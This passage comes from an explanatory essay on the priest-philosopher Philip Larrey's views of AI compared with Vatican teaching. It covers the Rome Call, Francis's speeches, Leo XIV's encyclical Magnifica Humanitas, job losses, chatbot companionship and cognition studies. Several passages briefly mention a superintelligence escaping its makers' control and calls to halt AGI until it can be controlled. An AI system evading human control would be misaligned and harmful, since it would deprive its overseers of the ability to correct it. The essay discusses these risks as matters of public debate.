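Larrey was most scared of AI built in countries "about which we know nothing", which he would not name to Thomas and Joseph. He argued that Western governments can at least question or subpoena the companies on their own territory. He also told Inside the Vatican that Vladimir Putin exaggerated only a little in saying that whoever controls the most advanced AI will control the world. Secret military projects are a reasonable worry, but "nothing" overstated how little was known about civilian AI. In January 2025 the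 Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it had trained the model, so outsiders could examine R1 more closely than they could ChatGPT.

### Can the Church influence global rules?

In a speech at the United Nations, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, called for a global regulatory framework on AI ethics. Larrey told Angelus that the world needed one but said, "I don't think we'll ever get it." When Boston College asked him later that autumn whether the Church could realistically have a meaningful effect on such a framework, he said that "the short answer is yes".

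The two answers are compatible if he had different things in mind, since governments may never agree on binding world rules, but the Church could still influence the voluntary principles that companies and governments adopt. The example he gave Boston College was the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with the Italian government, Microsoft and IBM. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability and privacy, according to Word&Way's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican Joined Religious Leaders to Change the Narrative*. Larrey told Angelus that the Rome Call also deals with job loss, which is not one of the six principles.

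Cisco's chief executive signed the Rome Call in April 2024, and religious leaders from many countries signed it in Hiroshima that July. These signings show that the Church can bring people together. But signing is voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking the principles, so a company under commercial pressure can sign and carry on much as before.

### What Francis asked for

In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis went beyond voluntary principles and urged countries to adopt a binding treaty on AI. He also wrote that technology which aggravates inequality and conflict "can never count as true progress", and he repeated the line that September in an address published by the Holy See Press Office (2024). Larrey asks executives whether a decision promotes human flourishing. Francis's test is more demanding on one point, because a product could help its users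 to flourish and still widen the gap between rich and poor.

In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Larrey told Inside the Vatican that Francis probably went because he sensed that the Catholic perspective was getting too little attention. Francis (2024) repeated the core of his G7 speech in *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*, addressed to the meeting in Hiroshima. He said that a machine can choose among options by fixed criteria or statistics, but only human beings can decide "in their hearts".

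Larrey had made the same distinction between choosing and deciding in 2019. He used it to explain what machines are, while Francis used it to argue that people must keep control over what AI programs choose. Francis's conclusion doesn't depend on the distinction, since someone who thinks a machine could really decide might still want a person to be answerable for a prison sentence or an air strike. Francis applied the principle to weapons and asked governments to ban those that select and kill people without human control.

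Larrey correctly expected the Vatican to follow these speeches with guidelines or a document on AI. In January 2025 it published *Antiqua et Nova*, on artificial and human intelligence. In it, the Vatican repeated that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and warned that AI-generated fake media could "gradually undermine the foundations of society", as Fortune (2025) reported. The Vatican wanted careful regulation of such fakes, but Larrey had put more trust in critical thinking, which he teaches, and in detection software that some of his students were writing.

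The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* also takes the risk of human extinction seriously, but discusses it in connection with autonomous weapons. Larrey had been more concerned about a superintelligence escaping its makers' control. The document also criticizes the industry more openly than he tends to, and objects to the power that a few companies hold over AI.

### Tegmark's appeal

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute brought a bolder request to the Vatican on 24 October 2024, asking the Church to call for a halt to work on AGI and superintelligence until someone works out how to control or align them. Catholic News Service reported that he cited human cloning as a precedent. He said companies could have made a great deal of money from it, but the Church opposed it and it is now illegal everywhere.

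Larrey probably helped to organise the conference, though Catholic News Service did not name an organiser. He had told Angelus that "we" had arranged several Vatican conferences on AI, including one at the end of October. In Boston College's *Builders Artificial Intelligence Forum*, he recalled that the forum first met in 2024 at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, where Tegmark spoke.

Larrey is not known to have answered the appeal in public. The closest he came to a reply was earlier, in his MIT debate with Tegmark. Larrey said that God had allowed people to invent AI, and that he considered it part of God's providence. Tegmark objected that the outcome depends on what people do with it. "He's absolutely right," Larrey told Thomas and Joseph, adding that he did not want to be naive.

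At a conference in Lisbon three weeks later, Tegmark contrasted using AI to solve real-world problems with building a technology that people might be unable to control, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). He was not asking anyone to give up AI altogether. Larrey could accept Tegmark's distinction without retracting anything he had said about human flourishing. Given his view of the market motive, he would find it harder to believe that a halt could succeed.

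Tegmark's cloning example is weaker than he made it sound. Many countries ban human cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it. Cloning also never had a large industry behind it, while AI companies earn money from each model on the way to AGI. Still, the example shows that moral disapproval can help keep a technically possible technology from spreading, which Larrey leaves out of his remarks about the market. Three months later the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, which did not call for a halt to AGI.

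## May 2025 to 2026: Pope Leo XIV, lost jobs and the AI encyclical

Pope Francis died in April 2025. On 8 May the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, an American who had worked for years as a missionary in Peru. Two days later he told them he had chosen the name Leo mainly because of Leo XIII, who wrote about capital and labour in his 1891 encyclical (a major papal teaching letter), *Rerum Novarum*. The new pope said the Church now faced "another industrial revolution", along with developments in AI.

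Larrey wrote an essay for Angelus that month about the pope's name. He expected Leo to start from *Antiqua et Nova* and apply the Church's social teaching to AI, as Leo XIII had applied it to factories. He thought technology executives would feel at ease with an American pope, though market forces would limit what the pope could achieve.

Larrey wrongly lists "the equal distribution of wealth" among the principles in *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialist attempts to level society. He asked employers to pay workers enough to live on, and he supported workers' associations. A Catholic who follows him can object when AI takes away people's livelihoods without believing that everyone should receive an equal share of the profits.

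In the same essay Larrey called AGI "perhaps the most pressing issue facing us all" and asked for guardrails and moral leadership to avoid "a major catastrophe for all of humanity". His tone was more anxious than in the previous autumn, when he had called an AI takeover a popular misconception. He hoped that the Church would work with Demis Hassabis to help the world control AGI, and named Max Tegmark as another important voice. Hassabis is trying to build AGI, whereas Tegmark had asked the Vatican seven months earlier to call for a halt. Larrey did not say whose advice the Church should take if they disagreed.

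He also wrote that no other part of the world had anything like the EU's AI Act. South Korea's parliament had passed a broad AI law the previous December, and China's binding rules on generative AI had been in place since 2023.

### Advice for bishops

The Catholic Register (2025) interviewed Larrey the day before he addressed Canada's Catholic bishops in Montreal that September. He said he had learned in Rome that "you never tell a bishop what to do", but that if any of them asked, he would advise them to teach parish priests about AI. Priests in Toronto had told him they had no idea what was going on.

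Larrey said the risks were high but people should not be afraid, because "Fear doesn't come from God." When someone at a conference asked whether God was happy with AI, Larrey said yes, because God gave people the capacity to create. Tegmark's objection at MIT also applies here, since people have used the same capacity to make nerve gas.

He doubted that the whole world would ever agree on how to use AI, and he advised Catholics to follow Leo's lead. Early in 2026, in *Pope Leo’s AI Moment*, he gave Turner another reason to do so, saying that the Vatican is the only state without a special interest in the technology. It has no AI industry to protect and no weapons programme, so it is easier to trust on these points than a government that wants its own companies to win. But the Vatican wants its account of the human person to prevail, and people who reject that account have no reason to treat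 the pope as neutral.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it in person ten days later. Mares (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be ‘disarmed’* that he opens it with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and humanity live together.

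The word "disarmed" drew the most attention. Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, his speech at the launch, said he had deliberately chosen a strong word. He compared AI to nuclear energy and wanted it freed from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He had heard about weapons that people can hardly control and algorithms that deny people healthcare or jobs because of prejudiced data. Disarming AI therefore covers civilian software as well as weapons, and it does not mean scrapping the technology. Sam Ransbotham, who teaches business analytics at Boston College, interpreted the word as disarming the race between companies.

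On 30 October Leo gave a short guide to the encyclical's teaching on AI. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI researchers and other experts, made five points:

- The future of AI depends on human choices, so people have a duty to guide its applications, change them and sometimes reject them.
- Machines are tools and not persons. Legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront "a faceless entity".
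- People must keep informed and effective control over decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.
- The benefits of AI should reach everyone, especially those most in need.
- The world needs international institutions that can put known ethical principles into practice, with independent oversight and remedies for harm.

Leo called the last of these perhaps the most urgent. Larrey thinks the main obstacle is that states do not agree about the ethics of AI, whereas Leo thinks people already know many of the right principles but lack the means to enforce them. Larrey says states disagree because they have too many interests at stake, and those interests could also make Leo's institutions hard to set up.

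### How Larrey reads it

Larrey told Angelus in June 2026 that the encyclical was more about the Church's social doctrine than about AI. By his count, only two of its five chapters deal with AI, and those are "not terribly specific". He thought Leo had to explain what a human being is before he could discuss how people should relate to machines. Michael McCarthy, a dean at Boston College, was also struck by how little of it is about AI as such.

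The count leaves out the fifth chapter, on war, although it covers AI weapons, and human control over them is among Leo's most concrete demands. An executive who sells software to a defence ministry would find fairly specific guidance there. In Boston College's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, Larrey also called the encyclical a "road map" for developing and using AI, which is an odd description of a document he finds so general.

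Some critics had called Leo a Luddite and others an enthusiast for technology. Larrey rejected both descriptions, and Leo's words support Larrey. In the speech that called for disarming AI, Leo also said, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence". On a flight home from France in September, he said he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe but that people could not just sit back (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*). Larrey gives anxious people similar advice.

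Larrey's summary is less accurate when he says Leo understands that AI is "here to stay" and that people have to learn to use it, because Leo also wants them to refuse some uses. Larrey has thought since 2023 that the market makes AI more or less unstoppable, and he may be reading his own view into the pope's.

### Will Silicon Valley ignore it?

A week after the launch, Larrey told Angelus that he had heard nothing about the encyclical from his contacts in Silicon Valley. He expected many of them to ignore it because it is long, full of quotations from earlier popes and written in what he calls "Vaticanese". He wished Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had been at the launch alongside Christopher Olah of Anthropic.

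Olah's presence shows that the silence was not total. He told the audience that AI companies need "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. In September Jasmine Sun, who covers AI for *The Atlantic*, said that even non-Catholics in San Francisco were looking for moral leadership and that the encyclical offered it. Her remarks, in National Catholic Reporter's *Catholic Church provides needed moral compass*, are one journalist's impression. Neither example is much evidence about the executives Larrey named, so his forecast still looks reasonable.

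Larrey told Angelus that Anthropic and the Vatican had been in contact for about two years, and that the acknowledgements in Anthropic's constitution for Claude include Archbishop Paul Tighe and Brian Patrick Green. Tighe works in the Vatican's department for culture and education. *Are We Building Babel or Jerusalem* (Calande, 2026) reports that Green directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University in California and has advised the Vatican on AI. The acknowledgements don't show which passages the two men influenced or whether they agree with the result. The Church and Anthropic plainly differ on one subject, since Anthropic leaves open whether Claude has moral status, while Leo says that AI feels neither joy nor pain.

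### Is AI a neutral tool?

In 2024 Larrey told Inside the Vatican that AI is a tool that can be used for good or evil, and that nothing inherent in it goes against human dignity. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo denies that AI is morally neutral. He also calls machines tools, but his point is that they are not persons, whereas Larrey meant that everything depends on the user.

The argument that technology is not neutral rests on how it is designed. Francis had made this argument at the G7 in 2024, when he said that people create a technology for a purpose and that it gives some people power over others. For example, if a company trains hiring software on its own prejudiced decisions, the software may repeat the prejudice, and a well-meaning manager who relies on it will turn away good applicants without knowing why. The harm comes from choices the developers made before the manager used the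 software.

Larrey could answer that this is a fault in one product, which better developers could fix. The same language model can help write a sermon or a scam. That is a fair defence of his claim that nothing *inherent* in AI offends human dignity, and Leo need not deny it, since he also speaks of technologies that relieve suffering. Aleksandar Tomic, another Boston College colleague, drew a message much like Larrey's from the encyclical, that people's intent matters more than the technology.

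The two positions are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, but they assign responsibility differently. "It depends on us" is vague about who "us" is, and a reader could easily take it to mean users. Leo's version makes it harder for companies to shift the blame. Larrey has good reason to accept it. He says the market motive drives AI, and if so, companies build their commercial purposes into their products. He also tells executives to ask whether each decision promotes human flourishing, which would make little sense if only users' decisions mattered.

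### Jobs

Larrey's forecasts about work changed in about two years. In the summer of 2024 he told Inside the Vatican that AI would replace many people's jobs, "but not in the near future". That autumn he told Angelus that AI was creating jobs for the time being. He expected governments to step in once AI began to take jobs, because they do not want mass unemployment. By June 2026 he said that job losses were "already happening" and would continue.

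The later claim has some support. Meta laid off thousands of people in 2026 as it pushed to adopt AI faster, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical warns of AI risks*. At the encyclical's launch, Olah warned of "a real possibility" that AI will replace human workers on a very large scale, Mares reported.

Layoffs are only a rough guide to how much work AI has taken over. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and layoff counts leave out graduates who were never hired. Larrey's earlier claim that AI was creating jobs could still be true, because people have to build the data centres. But those jobs do little for people who lose theirs, since few laid-off designers, for example, have the skills to wire a data centre.

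Larrey told Angelus that people in the AI industry had been warning of job losses for at least five or six years, so if the losses catch you unaware, "it's kind of your own fault". He is right that the industry gave warnings. Altman argued in a 2021 essay that AI would shift power from labour to capital, and in May 2025 Dario Amodei said it could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. But less than two years before he spoke to Angelus, Larrey himself had told readers that the losses were not near. A warning is also of limited use to a customer-service worker who cannot stop her employer from buying the software.

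Larrey's remark is harsher than the teaching of Leo XIII or Leo XIV. Leo XIII, whom Turner quotes, blamed "the hardheartedness of employers and the greed of unchecked competition" and did not tell factory workers that they should have foreseen the machines. Leo XIV said at the launch of his encyclical that nobody can be "reduced to productivity", and he treats access to the benefits of innovation as a matter of justice.

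His prediction that governments will protect jobs remains untested on a large scale, and it fits poorly with his belief that the market motive is nearly impossible to overcome. A government can keep people in jobs that have to be done in person, such as nursing. Protecting translators or programmers would be much harder, because foreign competitors could use AI to do the same work and sell it more cheaply.

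### Romance with chatbots

When asked which of the threats Leo describes worried him most, Larrey said all of them, but singled out emotional and romantic relationships with AI. He had told the DePaul conference a month earlier, Gervasini reported, that many students have trouble forming relationships and turn to AI instead. He objected that the relationship is "not real" because the machine has no soul. Leo has raised a similar concern, writing that systems that simulate empathy and friendship intrude on human relationships at their deepest level.

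Someone who enjoys a chatbot's company may know that it has no soul and still not care. A better argument for Larrey would start from human flourishing. Friends and spouses need things, get tired and disagree, and people learn to care for others partly by putting up with this. A company that earns money from long conversations has little reason to build a companion that makes such demands. In 2024 Larrey told Angelus about Caryn Marjorie, an influencer whose fans paid to talk to a chatbot that imitated her. He said it made $70,000 in a week.

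Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants chose how long to chat. Lonely people may simply have chatted more, so the result fits Larrey's worry but doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness.

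### The MIT study on thinking

Larrey's biggest concern in the June interview was AI's effect on people's alertness and long-term development. He said a recent MIT study had linked heavier AI use to a larger loss of mental ability, and that "now we have the empirical evidence".

He did not name the study, but he probably meant *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues. They recruited 54 adults from universities around Boston and divided them into three groups. One group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and the third with no help. Each person wrote three essays, in separate sessions, while wearing a cap that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Connections between brain regions were strongest in the people who wrote without help and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT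 users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two people in each of the other groups.

Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was still lower than that of people who had practised unaided. This is the most worrying result, but it comes from nine people who were writing without help for the first time in the experiment, while the comparison group had already had three sessions to get used to it.

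If this is the study Larrey had in mind, he overstated it. Kosmyna and her colleagues did not measure general cognitive ability or compare light users of AI with heavy ones. Weaker brain connectivity during a task may only mean that the task took less effort, as arithmetic does with a calculator. The researchers asked journalists not to write that ChatGPT makes people stupid. They did find that people remember little of an essay that a chatbot largely wrote for them, which is reason enough for a teacher to worry.

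Larrey, who sits on Boston College's AI steering committee, said such evidence helps teachers persuade students to use AI less often. In 2023 he refused to ban ChatGPT and presented it as a partner in writing. He still does not want a ban, but he now puts more weight on the fear that people would grow lazy, which he voiced in his first interviews about ChatGPT.

### Superintelligence and the October meeting

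The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute jointly organised the October meeting, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. Tegmark was therefore now working with the Vatican, which was part of what Larrey had hoped for in 2025. The other speakers included Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. In *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026) called Leo the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders. Neither Marcus nor Catholic Culture mentions Hassabis.

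Russell told the meeting that the leading developers admit there is a good chance everyone will die if they build superhuman machines. None of Leo's five points was a call to stop them. He came closest when he said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

The Future of Life Institute had asked for more in October 2025, when its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, signed it. Larrey is not known to have signed, but the list is so long that he could have done so without anyone reporting it. His doubt that anyone can stop the technology doesn't rule out his signing, because he had the same doubt in 2023 and signed the pause letter anyway.

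Leo made a more definite request about lethal autonomous weapons, urging the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning them. Years of talks there had produced no binding rules, partly because the United States and Russia have long resisted a treaty. Larrey had blamed state interests of this kind when he told Turner that a universal consensus was nearly impossible.
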